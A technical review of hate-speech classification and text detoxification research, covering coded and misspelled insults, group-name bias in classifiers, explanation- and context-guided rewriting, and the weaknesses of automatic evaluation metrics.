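A model can't interpret a word correctly if the word, or its insulting sense, is newer than the model's training text. "Gammon" used to mean only ham, but in Britain it has become a political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most were worse at detecting hate in the later posts. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The paper suggests that the models rely too much on older associations, such as "gammon" as ham.

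Most of GPT-4o's decline probably occurred because hateful posts were rarer in the later test data, which lowers F1. One small model in the test found no hateful posts, and its scores on the harmless ones imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. If GPT-4o had caught the same share of hateful posts and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones in both years, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63.

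Their second experiment isolates the effect of vocabulary better because it pairs 341 sentences with copies in which a recent word replaces an older one of the same meaning. Six of the 20 models gave the two versions different verdicts in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective API in 2.9%. Because the new words include "doomscrolling" and "long covid", the experiment measures how easily an unfamiliar word changes a verdict rather than how well models recognise new insults.

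### Coded terms with an innocent meaning

Coded terms are harder still, because they are familiar words that the model has learned to treat as harmless. French forum users chose "Suédois" (Swedes) as an ethnic code word to get past automated filters, according to Delaval and colleagues. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) describes a similar use of "Abdul", which can be an ordinary given name or a coded term for Muslims. Users can also switch to another word once moderators recognize the code.

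People who know a code can point to it quite precisely. In Firoozfar and colleagues' posts, the two annotators agreed on which words belonged to a disguised expression with a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.44 for the implicit hate in ParsHate. Language models are less reliable. Firoozfar and colleagues gave three of them either a plain prompt with four examples or the same prompt plus descriptions of 11 ways to disguise meaning, such as metaphors, emoji and sound-alike words.

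| Model | Expressions found, plain prompt | Expressions found, with descriptions | Marks that were correct, plain prompt | Marks that were correct, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 62% | 79% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 66% | 75% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53% | 59% | 68% | 71% |

Even with the descriptions, the models missed at least a third of the expressions, under lenient scoring that counted a mark as correct if it overlapped the right words by roughly half. Newer models may do better. Narrower descriptions from earlier research sometimes made the results worse than the plain prompt did, perhaps because they drew attention away from everything they left out. *IYKYK* (2025) cites a related finding that a language model explained the hidden meanings of dog whistles better when the prompt defined the term.

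Model size also matters. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports that, on ambiguous homophones in Chinese online reviews, GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.63, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.26. Toxicity classifiers built on BERT are far smaller than either model.

A coded term is hard to replace even after it has been found. A language model that takes "Swedes" literally will probably suggest another nationality. The resulting sentence may hide the insult from people who know the code, but it makes no sense to anyone. Replacing the term with the name of the group it stands for would make the hostility explicit.

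### Altered spellings

Commenters also disguise insults by changing a character, as in "rub_ish". People read this easily, but a classifier's tokenizer may split it into "rub", "_" and "ish", none of which is offensive. Even if the classifier recognises the word, its importance may be spread over the pieces. Three pieces with scores of 0.15 add up to 0.45, but XDetox compares each token separately with its threshold, so at a threshold of 0.25 it would mask none of them.

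Software can reverse common substitutions, such as "@" for "a", before it runs the classifier. This doesn't help when an asterisk could stand for several letters, or when people use invented words such as "unalive" for "kill". *Stronger Together* (2025) lists "unalive" as algospeak, vocabulary people use to avoid automated moderation.

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, gave 15 texts with partly masked swear words and insults to three models that rewrite whole sentences. They read the rewrites themselves and counted those that were non-toxic and kept the original meaning. A model trained on the ParaDetox sentence pairs produced two acceptable rewrites, and a BART model trained on pairs from ChatGPT produced eight. Their own system, DetoxLLM, a version of Llama 2 that first explains why the text is toxic, produced 12.

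The ParaDetox model left "what a rub_ish excuse for a reason" unchanged, while BART wrote "ridiculous excuse" and DetoxLLM wrote "What a poor reason for an excuse." BART also turned "that rac!st place" into "that rac! First place", apparently because it read the end of the disguised word as "1st". Fifteen texts are too few to measure how much better one model is than another, and all three models are old. But the ParaDetox model clearly failed, since it left the disguised word in place in most of the texts.

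Khondaker and colleagues also generated 5,000 short sentences with altered toxic words and had two classifiers judge the rewrites. One classifier judged 93.3% of the ParaDetox model's rewrites non-toxic, and the other 84.9%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the model's two successes out of 15, unless the classifiers, like the model, often failed to recognise the disguised words. The same weakness would affect CF-Detox, which accepts a rewrite once its classifier labels it non-toxic. CF-Detox might never try to rewrite a comment with a disguised insult, or might accept a rewrite that still contains the insult.

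### Group names in harmless sentences

Classifiers also make the opposite error and react to words that aren't toxic, as Jigsaw's early service did with "I am a gay man". The training text is largely the cause. Hate speech is rare, so researchers look for it on hostile forums or by searching for keywords. In the resulting collections, the name of a group that is often attacked appears in many hateful posts and few ordinary ones, so a classifier that treats the name as evidence of hate is usually right on that data. Neutral names also occur in many of the same sentences as slurs for the same group, so a classifier that uses this similarity to recognise new insults can mistake a neutral name for one.

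Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used feature importance to expose this. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and scored words with a method called Sampling and Occlusion. The method replaces the words around a phrase $p$ with alternatives from a language model, measures how much masking $p$ lowers the hate score $s$ each time, and takes the average:

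$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus p})\bigr]$$

The 20 words with the highest average importance included slurs, but also "Jews", "Muslim", "Islam" and "mosques". "Nitrous" was also on the list, probably because it shares a piece with a slur when BERT's tokenizer splits it. Kennedy and colleagues then ran the classifier on New York Times texts that mention any of 25 group names. They assumed these texts contained no hate speech outside quotations, but BERT labelled 22% of them as hateful.

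### Penalising the importance of group names

To correct the bias, Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss for wrong verdicts, $S$ is the list of 25 names and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A name with an importance of 2 adds $4\alpha$ to the loss, while one with an importance of 0.5 adds $0.25\alpha$. Because $\phi$ is an average over many contexts, the penalty mainly stops the classifier from responding to a name by itself, and the classifier can still respond to a name combined with hostile words.

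| Training | News texts correctly labelled | Hateful Gab posts found | Precision on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Names deleted from all texts | 89.8% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| Weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 83.2% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| Strong penalty ($\alpha = 1$) | 90.1% | 69.4% | 64.3% |

Deleting the names reduced false alarms about as much as the strong penalty did, but the classifier then found fewer hateful posts. The strong penalty avoided this but lowered precision on Gab. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable. After the penalty, "Muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the importance ranking, and "blamed" and "poisoned" rose into the top 20, but so did "stayed" and "alive", which are no better as signs of hate than the names were.

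A classifier can be right to give a group name high importance. An insult counts as hate speech only if it attacks a protected group, so a hate speech classifier should need the group's name. Balkır and colleagues found that group names were more necessary for classifiers trained on hate speech labels than for those trained on labels for abuse in general. However, some of their classifiers treated a group name as sufficient on its own, which is an error.

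The penalty protects only the group names on the list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, using templates such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___" filled with group names. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a classifier scores a hateful sentence above a harmless one containing the same group name. Random guessing would give 50%.

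| Training | Classifier for misogynistic tweets | Classifier for hate against many groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0 | 69.4 |
| Penalty on listed names | 78.1 | 56.2 |
| Same penalty, "woman" and "women" missing from the list | 68.6 | not tested |
| Penalty on narrow attention | 80.1 | 74.3 |

With the two most relevant words missing, the penalty did more harm than good. The last row is Attanasio and colleagues' own method, which needs no list. It measures how widely each token $i$ spreads its attention $a_{ij}$ over the text, using the entropy

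$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

and rewards the model during training for keeping this high, so that no single word dominates. The improvement is real but limited. At 80.1, the classifier still ranks one pair in five the wrong way round, and on Italian tweets every version scored at or below chance.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether 16 variants of feature importance can warn of bias. They defined the bias of a verdict as the change in the classifier's probability when another group's name replaces the original one. They took 4,000 verdicts by the language model Qwen3-4B on comments that mention race and split them in half by how much importance a gradient method gave to the racial term. The average change was 5.0 percentage points in the half with higher importance and 0.1 in the other half. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly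 which verdicts were biased, it flagged only 86, and the average change for those was less than 0.1 points.

Importance scores can be good at flagging biased predictions. The best methods on this test, such as occlusion and the length of the gradient vector, weren't necessarily the most faithful. Wang and colleagues also confirmed that penalising the importance of group names can reduce bias in newer models. But penalising attention to these names during training makes attention much worse at revealing the remaining bias. Anyone who corrects a classifier with one kind of importance score should therefore check the result with another.

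### XDetox and the remark about Black girls

In target-then-replace, a biased classifier leads the software to remove the name of the group. An appendix by Lee and colleagues contains an example. Someone reassures a listener that a man won't bother her and adds, "He doesn't like black girls." XDetox changed this sentence to "He doesn't like to talk to girls." Lee and colleagues present the change as a success on an implicit stereotype, where every word is harmless by itself, and say older systems may struggle with such cases.

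Their view can be defended. The remark hurts because it tells the listener that the man rejects her for being Black. No sensible list of toxic words would contain "black", yet XDetox evidently changed the text at that point. Its new sentence doesn't mention race but still gives a reason why he won't bother her. MaRCo's version, "He doesn't like the idea of a new government", is about a different topic.

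But XDetox may have masked "black" only because its classifier had learned to associate the word with toxic comments, as Kennedy and colleagues' classifier did with other group names. If so, it would also mask the word in "He teaches black girls to code", and its success here would not come from recognising a stereotype. The rewrite also changes the claim from a man rejecting Black girls to him avoiding talking to girls at all, which adds a slight, either on girls or on him, that the speaker didn't make.

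Other examples from the same paper make the second explanation more likely. XDetox changed "I'm basically blacker than you" to "I'm basically a friend of you". It also changed a complaint that the country is "ruined all because of diversity and gaydom" into praise for a country that is "great all because of diversity and inclusion", reversing the writer's opinion. Both rewrites remove the reference to a group, regardless of what the sentence says about it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites sometimes lose the original meaning. They don't show the importance scores for the remark about Black girls or test "black" in a harmless sentence, so the second explanation remains unconfirmed.

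### Telling a toxic word from an associated one

An importance ranking doesn't separate insults from names of groups. When Attanasio and colleagues listed the words their misogyny classifier focused on most narrowly, "stupid" and "girls" were both in the top ten.

One check is to put the word into neutral sentences, such as "My neighbour is ___". If people find "My neighbour is Muslim" harmless but the classifier scores it as toxic, the classifier is reacting to an association. People have to judge the sentences because a biased classifier would also give a high score to a real insult, such as "My neighbour is an idiot". A word with two senses needs to be tested in both. "Gammon" should score low in a recipe and high in a comment about a voter, and a classifier that gives it the same score in both does not distinguish the two senses.

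Another check is to change only the group named in a sentence. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts different group names into sentences such as "___ should not be allowed to live here" and calculates the variance of the toxicity scores. In its illustration, a model scores the sentence 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. With GPT-3.5 on implicitly hateful tweets, the variance averaged about 0.11, a typical deviation of about a third of the scale.

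Ren and colleagues then prompt the model to give all versions nearly equal scores, and report that the variance falls to about 0.00007. But the prompt tells the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to a common score in turn, and these offsets alone produce a variance of 0.000067. The swap is useful for finding a problem, but the low variance doesn't show that the common score is right.

Some scores should also change when the group named in a comment changes. "You speak well for an Arab guy" draws on a particular stereotype, and "You speak well for a French guy" doesn't insult anyone in the same way. Passing the swap test doesn't mean that a classifier is equally accurate for every group, either. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on copies of comments with the racial terms swapped, which cut the average change in its outputs from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the gap between Black and white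 people in the share of toxic comments it missed grew from 10 to 18 points.

For detoxification, the most direct way to check whether a word is toxic is to replace it with a neutral expression for the same thing and ask people whether the result is still offensive. "Those clowns in accounting lost the invoice" becomes inoffensive when "people" replaces "clowns", so "clowns" was the toxic part. The complaint about newcomers to California stays just as hostile when "people from Portland" replaces "Portlanders", so the hostility doesn't come from the name. Developers could run this check once for each word that their classifier often highlights and exempt the harmless names from masking. However, if "black" is exempt, XDetox might find nothing to change in the remark about Black girls and leave it offensive.

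## Rewriting texts in which no toxic part can be marked

When the toxicity isn't in any particular word or phrase, software can work from the meaning of the whole text. It can write down what the text implies and use that to guide the rewrite, have a language model explain the problem and reword everything, or look up the background that the text relies on. It can also leave the text unchanged and ask a person. The examples below apply each option to the sarcastic remark "Great job, it only took you four tries to spell your own name", with invented scores and rewrites.

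### Recognising scores that can't be used

Suppose a classifier gives the remark 0.80 and an empty text 0.02, and the highest Shapley values are 0.11 for "great" and 0.10 for "only". These scores are flat because the top word accounts for just 14% of the total of 0.78, compared with 89% for "idiot" in "Wrong again, idiot". A comment with ten insults can have equally flat scores, so it helps to check whether the top words are insults before dismissing them.

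LIME and KernelSHAP score words using randomly altered copies of the text, so their scores can change from run to run. The simplest check is to run them several times and compare the top three words. If the words differ, using more copies may solve the problem. If they still differ depending on whether the software deletes a word, masks it or replaces it with a neutral one, the ranking reflects that choice as much as the text.

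High scores on harmless words are harder to spot because they can also be stable. The scores alone aren't enough to detect the error, so people have to judge whether the text is still toxic when those words are replaced with neutral ones.

A list of suspect words doesn't solve this either. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) uses such a list to clean up a language model's own output. A listed word triggers a check of the whole sentence, and the model rewrites any sentence it judges toxic. This saves computation, but a sarcastic sentence with no listed word never reaches that check. To catch implicit toxicity, the whole-sentence check has to run on every text.

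### Writing down what the text implies

The first option is to put the implied meaning into words and decide which parts of it to keep. For the spelling remark, this could work as follows:

1. List what the text claims and implies: the person misspelled their name three times, and the person is stupid.
2. Keep the first claim and drop the second.
3. Write a new sentence from what is left: "There were typos in your name the first three times."
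4. Ask a reader, or a language model that hasn't seen the original, what the new sentence implies. If the answer is still that the person is stupid, try again.

The fourth step would catch a rewrite that only removes "Great job" and leaves the mockery in place.

ToxiREX, Schouten and colleagues' collection of Reddit comments, offers a more detailed format for the first step. Annotators write one sentence stating a comment's main toxic implication. They then record which person or group the implication is about and whether it concerns their situation, qualities or behaviour. They also note whether the implication is positive or negative, whether it compares the subject with anyone else, whether it is about the past, present or future, and whether sarcasm conveys it.

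The annotators also rate, on three scales, how strongly the author seems to believe the implication, wish for it, and feel responsible for its truth. These distinctions matter because "You'll lose your job" can be a warning, a wish or a threat, and a rewrite could keep the prediction without the wish.

One thread in ToxiREX is about Ukrainians who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw. A commenter asks, without using a rude word, why they think it is okay to protest in a country that isn't theirs. The annotators recorded that the question accuses Ukrainian refugees in Poland of behaving badly compared with Polish citizens, and that the commenter believes this but doesn't want it to be true. Writing down the implication also shows that rewriting has limits here, because a polite version such as "Refugees should stay out of their host country's politics" expresses the same opinion, and readers who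 objected to the opinion will still object.

The test set has just under 3,000 comments, and GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 more for training. Schouten and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with the annotators' on 47 English comments in which all three annotators had found a toxic implication:

| GPT-4o's answer | Comments |
|---|---|
| Identical to at least one annotator's | 10 |
| The same apart from a small difference | 13 |
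| No implication found | 14 |
| No match with any annotator | 10 |

GPT-4o therefore interpreted the comment as an annotator did in about half of the cases. This figure may underrate GPT-4o, since its free-text sentence often matched an annotator's even when its answers to the detailed questions didn't. But these were the comments people agreed on most, and GPT-4o still found nothing in 30% of them. Newer models would probably do better.

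GPT-4o was worse at marking the words behind an implication than at stating it. For English comments, GPT-4o and an annotator both marked an average of 18% of the words that either had marked. The two results use different measures, but they suggest that a model can often state an implication without finding the words that people would mark.

People often disagree about whether a comment has a toxic implication. At least one annotator found one in 1,188 of the test comments, but all three did in only 206 of these (17%). Software that rewrites a comment to remove one stated implication may therefore remove a meaning that most readers did not see.

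*HateMirage* (2026) uses a simpler format for comments that build on false stories, stating the target, the intent and the implication separately. For the spelling remark, these might be "the person addressed", "to mock" and "the person is stupid". This format is probably enough for a website that only needs to suggest new wording.

### Explaining the toxicity, then rewriting everything

DetoxLLM uses one model to generate both the explanation and the rewrite. Khondaker and colleagues had ChatGPT write non-toxic versions of toxic comments, toxic versions of harmless ones, and explanations of up to three sentences. They used their toxicity classifiers to filter out unsuitable pairs, then trained Llama 2 to generate an explanation followed by a rewrite based on it. For the spelling remark, such a model might generate an explanation that the praise is sarcastic and mocks someone for struggling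 with a trivial task, then the rewrite "It took a few tries to get your name right."

To see what the explanation adds, one can compare the same models trained with and without it. These are the results on comments from several websites, most of which weren't in the training data:

| Model | Training | Rewrites judged non-toxic | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Rewrite only | 92.0% | 55.7 |
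| Llama 2 | Explanation, then rewrite | 95.9% | 58.1 |
| BART | Rewrite only | 83.0% | 52.2 |
| BART | Explanation, then rewrite | 87.3% | 38.1 |
| T5 | Rewrite only | 75.4% | 54.3 |
| T5 | Explanation, then rewrite | 74.1% | 40.6 |

Llama 2 did better on both measures when it explained the comment before rewriting it, although a second measure of similarity fell from 91.8 to 88.2. Similarity dropped sharply for BART and T5, which are far smaller. They may have been unable to do both tasks at once, or may have rewritten the explanation instead of the comment.

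In a human evaluation on 200 texts, annotators gave one of the top two ratings to 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites of texts that could be detoxified. The figure was 65.6% for BART trained on the same data without explanations, and 40.6% for the older ParaDetox model. Most of the improvement over ParaDetox therefore seems to come from the new training data.

Khondaker and colleagues also tested DetoxLLM and other systems on implicit toxicity, using machine-written texts from ToxiGen. Two classifiers labelled DetoxLLM's rewrites non-toxic more often than the other systems' rewrites. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because classifiers often miss implicit toxicity and nobody checked whether the implied insults were gone.

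*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) adds steps to the prompt instead of training a model. GPT-4 first describes a sentence's toxicity level, tone, style and implied sentiment. Software uses this description to assign the sentence to one of three groups, which for English are roughly vulgar, condescending and casual. GPT-4 then rewrites the sentence using a prompt that includes a description of the group and an example.

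The method's average score over nine languages was 0.331, compared with 0.324 for a prompt that contained only examples. The score combines non-toxicity, similarity to the original and closeness to human rewrites. The score rose in seven languages but fell from 0.475 to 0.326 in English, so the extra steps don't reliably raise it.

These results are also weak evidence about sarcasm, because Dementieva and colleagues' data covers only vulgar and profane language. The steps identify the tone of a text but not what it implies, so a model could correctly describe the spelling remark as condescending and still replace it with a more polite way of calling the person stupid.

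*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) reports that another rewriting system often did worse on sarcasm and subtle stereotypes than on profanity. In its example, the system rewrote an obscene insult about New Zealanders as "New Zealanders need to get a mention". Because the insult is explicit, the example shows a poor rewrite more than a failure on implicit toxicity.

### Supplying the conversation or background

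Context can change whether a text should be rewritten, as well as how. Suppose the person addressed had just written, "Finally got my own name right on this form, fourth time lucky!" If the reply comes from a friend, the spelling remark is probably banter, and rewriting it would spoil the joke. But the same remark is cruel if the person had asked for help because of dyslexia.

*RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) tested how much background information improves Llama 3.1's ability to recognise and explain implicit misogyny. The Italian data consists of 1,120 Facebook comments on news articles. With only the comment and an English prompt, the model recognised 77.1% of them as misogynistic. Adding the article's headline raised the share to 89.1%. With an Italian prompt, the headline raised the share from 83.8% to 86.5%.

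The next step was to add background to the prompt, retrieved from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary and two books on misogyny. Passages from the books worked best and raised the share of Italian comments recognised to 92.3%. On English texts, the same books lowered the share from 96.6% to 72.3%. The English texts contain more slurs and stock jokes, so they need less background, and irrelevant passages may have interfered with recognition.

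Every text in both collections is misogynistic, so a model that labelled everything misogynistic would score 100%, and these figures don't measure how often the extra background leads to false alarms.

The benefit of background is clearer in the explanations. One Italian comment reads, in translation, "The female superiority". Without background, the model interpreted it as a statement that women have more awareness and autonomy. With a passage from one of the books, it recognised the phrase as ironic and treated female superiority as suspect. Another comment calls silence "dignified" in response to praise for Elena Cecchettin, who had spoken publicly after her sister's murder. The model needed the Wikipedia article to explain that this comment calls women undignified for speaking about their suffering.

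Two of the researchers compared explanations for 100 texts in each language without knowing which system had written them. For the Italian texts, they preferred an explanation written with background information in 88 of 200 judgments and the one written without it in 18. They chose explanations of both kinds in 33 judgments and found none good enough to choose in 61. The comparison favored background information because up to three explanations with it competed against one without.

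Searching by words can also retrieve irrelevant background. One Italian comment, replying to a post about a woman who covers up at night for safety, complains that men get beaten up for a single wrong word. The slang dictionary returned an expression for baring one's breasts because of a matching word. That expression doesn't help explain the comment, which plays down women's fear of violence by presenting men as the real victims.

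### Written explanations against word scores

A written explanation can state why the spelling remark is insulting, which word scores cannot do. Word scores have the advantage of being calculated from the classifier itself, whereas a convincing written explanation may have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its verdict.

In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) trained two language models to label hate speech and explain the labels. To create training data, they asked the models to justify the correct label for each post and then every wrong label. The models usually complied. Further training taught them to prefer the explanations for correct labels.

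After training, over 96% of the explanations supported the model's own label, according to checks by GPT-4o-mini. The labels were much less reliable. With 256 training examples per category, the better model's average F1 was 0.69 for telling implicit hate, explicit hate and harmless posts apart, and 0.60 for sorting implicit hate into six kinds, including irony. Many explanations must therefore have supported a wrong label. Checking an explanation against its label can catch contradictions, but it can't show that the label is right.

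Readers can't rely on fluency to judge an explanation either. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations of a hate speech detector's verdicts. They rated explanations of wrong verdicts lower for content but still found them acceptably fluent. Some explanations also exaggerated how toxic a text was, and a rewriting model that follows such an explanation would probably remove too much. *HateXScore* (2026) found that explanation quality differed more between model families for implicit hate than for explicit hate, so the choice of model matters more for implicit hate.

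Annotators gave 86% of DetoxLLM's explanations the top rating for relevance and 70% the top rating for how convincing they were. These ratings measure plausibility, so they don't show whether the model used the explanation when it rewrote the text.

One way to test a written explanation is to change the detail it gives as the cause of the toxicity, then rescore the text with the classifier. If the spelling remark is toxic because the task is trivial, substituting a difficult task should make it harmless, as in "Great job, it only took you four tries to climb Everest". A drop in the score from 0.80 to 0.10 would support the explanation, but a drop to only 0.75 would mean the classifier is probably reacting to something else, such as the phrase "it only took you". A firm conclusion would require several such changes.

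A developer who wants to repair the classifier needs to know what it relied on, so a written explanation that hasn't been tested for this is of little use. A website operator who wants to spare readers an insult can use the explanation as long as it describes the text correctly, even if the classifier relied on something else.

### When the insult is the point

"Great job, you sent the invoice to the wrong client again" is sarcastic, but it contains a complaint that can be stated without the sarcasm: "You sent the invoice to the wrong client again." The spelling remark contains no such complaint. "There were typos in your name the first three times" is a polite and accurate rewrite, but the person already knows this, and the rewrite drops the author's purpose, which was to mock them.

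ToxiREX's categories suggest, as a rule of thumb, keeping claims about what someone did and dropping claims about what someone is. This works for the invoice example and partly for the name example. It works less well for groups, because an accusation about behaviour can itself be toxic, as in the complaint that people from Portland are ruining California's culture.

A rewrite can also be worse than the original. *Text Detoxification* (2025) includes a complaint that the Catholic Church welcomes unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people. The prompt's model answer is "The church is full of unrighteous people", which drops the comparison the author's argument rested on and insults everyone in the church instead. The original criticism is harsh, but it is hard to find a part that could be cut without weakening the argument.

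Khondaker and colleagues call a text non-detoxifiable if nobody can remove the toxicity without changing the meaning. DetoxLLM rewrites such texts anyway, but a second model compares the rewrite with the original and warns the user if the meaning has changed. The second model is a version of BERT trained on pairs of texts that ChatGPT labelled as equivalent or not.

In a test, it classified 82.7% of pairs correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing and 79.3% for a BERT model trained on ordinary paraphrases. The test may have been too easy, because people had written the rewrites of the detoxifiable texts and a model had written the others, so differences in style could have revealed which were which. A warning also doesn't prove that a text is non-detoxifiable, since a bad rewrite of an ordinary insult changes the meaning too.

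Such texts seem to be common in some collections. Dementieva and colleagues' annotators could detoxify only 1,103 of 3,521 toxic German texts and 1,181 of 2,100 Arabic ones. The German texts came partly from hate speech collections, and the project excluded deep insults and hatred, so the share of such texts may be smaller on ordinary forums.

### Passing the text to a person

Referral makes sense when the word scores are unusable and the other options don't give a clear result. Typically, two explanations of the same text conflict, the interpretation depends on a conversation the software doesn't have access to, or every rewrite either keeps the insult or triggers a warning about the meaning.

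On a website that suggests milder wordings, the author is the best person to ask what the remark was supposed to mean. Dementieva and colleagues also recommend offering rewrites as suggestions instead of imposing them. For the spelling remark, the website could show "This may come across as calling the person stupid" along with the version about typos. The author can then accept that version, write something else or explain that the remark was a joke between friends.

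A moderator needs more information: the original text, the preceding messages, the possible readings and the reason for the referral. Crescenzi and colleagues cite research in which structured explanations helped moderators decide faster. But a confident explanation could sway a moderator towards a wrong reading, so it is safer to show the conversation before the explanation. A second moderator's opinion is worth having when readers understand a remark differently.

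Developers who clean millions of training texts can't have people read every unclear case. They can leave such texts out and lose some harmless sarcasm, or keep them and accept some implicit toxicity. Replacing the highest-scoring words anyway would be worse than either, because it could damage the text, leave the insult in place and lower the toxicity score enough that later checks miss the insult.

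## Judging the rewritten text

A good rewrite is no longer toxic, keeps the rest of the message and reads well. Researchers usually check all three with software, because paying people to read thousands of rewrites is expensive. Software is fairly good at detecting that a swear word has been removed, but it can score a rewrite highly even if it still insults someone or means the opposite of the original.

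### The usual measures

Researchers measure toxicity by reporting either the share of rewrites that a classifier labels non-toxic, often called accuracy, or the average toxicity score. Neither figure shows what the system changed. If a classifier gives a sarcastic insult a score of 0.08, a system that returns the insult unchanged counts as successful.

Embedding similarity measures content preservation. A model turns the original and the rewrite into vectors $u$ and $v$, and the software calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

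$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences, so swapping "ruined" for "great" may hardly lower the similarity between the original text and the rewrite. Removing an insult lowers the similarity, even though the purpose of the rewrite is to remove it.

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Bhan and colleagues count whole words and convert the result into the share of words left unchanged. The score treats all words alike, so adding "not" changes it as much as adding "really".

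Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency. For a text of $n$ words, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each word after reading the ones before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Common phrases therefore score better than slang or rare names, however well written the text is. XDetox lowered the perplexity of the DynaHate texts from 223 to 120, and part of that may come simply from replacing unusual words with common ones.

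Many papers combine the three qualities into a joint score, the average over all $N$ texts of

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{STA}_i \times \text{SIM}_i \times \text{FL}_i$$

STA (style transfer accuracy) measures non-toxicity, SIM measures similarity to the original and FL measures fluency, each from 0 to 1. Multiplying them prevents a system from getting a high score for polite gibberish. But the product doesn't show which of the three scores was low. A system with 0.5 for non-toxicity and 0.9 for the other two leaves a lot of toxicity behind, yet it gets the same 0.405 as a system with 0.5 for similarity and 0.9 for the other two, which loses a lot of content.

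The joint score can also rank software's rewrites above people's. Lee and colleagues list a joint score of 0.66 for the human rewrites on ParaDetox, below both XDetox and the best trained rewriter. The human rewrites were the least toxic of the three, but also the least similar to the toxic originals (0.77, against 0.85 and 0.88). Rewording more of a comment to make it polite therefore lowered the joint score.

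The PAN competition changed its formula in 2025 to address this. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), similarity to the original now counts for 40% of the content score and similarity to a human rewrite for 60%. This gives credit for rewording the way a person would, but it requires a human rewrite of every test text, which doesn't exist for texts that people can't detoxify.

### How well the measures match human ratings

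Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, compared automatic measures with human ratings of detoxified texts. These are the correlations for English, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none:

| Quality | Usual measure | Its correlation | GPT-4's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | Classifier verdict | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Content | Embedding similarity | 0.28 | 0.46 |
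| Content | BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | Perplexity under GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Overall | Combination of older measures | −0.04 | 0.65 |

The combined score, a geometric mean of the three qualities, did not usefully predict people's ratings of a rewrite. The fluency correlations may be low partly because language models wrote most of the rewrites. If nearly all the rewrites read well, their fluency ratings vary little, which leaves little for a measure to predict.

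*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings on about 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems in nine languages. Of three joint scores, an older one that measured fluency by character overlap with a human rewrite correlated least with the human ratings in every language. The paper also tested a toxicity measure that takes the original into account. A rewrite gets 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the original, and 1 if the classifier rates it at least as neutral as a human rewrite. This measure matched human ratings better than the classifier's output for the rewrite alone in every language except English.

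Large language models vary a lot as judges. When Mukherjee and colleagues prompted the small model Llama 3.1 8B to rate rewrites overall, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with human ratings. After Protasov and colleagues trained the same model on human ratings, it had the highest correlation for toxicity in five of nine languages. Even a trained judge needs a baseline for comparison, because the one PAN used in 2025 gave unchanged toxic texts about half the score of human rewrites.

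A judge can also get the overall ranking right but miss the detail. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (July 2026) compared 60 pairs of rewrites, one from a prompt that focused on toxic spans and one from a prompt that let the model reword everything. People preferred the freer rewrites overall, and so did GPT-4o, but its preferences didn't vary between parts of the study in the same way as people's. This is a problem for studying which kinds of text benefit from word-level guidance.

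### Why the guide can't be the judge

CF-Detox searches for rewrites until its own classifier labels one non-toxic. If the same classifier then scored the results, nearly every completed search would count as a success.

Searching for a replacement that the classifier passes also selects for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes 5% of toxic texts, and a system tries 20 replacements that all leave a comment toxic. If the errors were independent, the chance that the classifier would pass at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 200 replacements, it would be almost certain. Real errors aren't independent, but a classifier that is right 95% of the time on ordinary comments can still be wrong far more often on rewrites chosen because it passed them.

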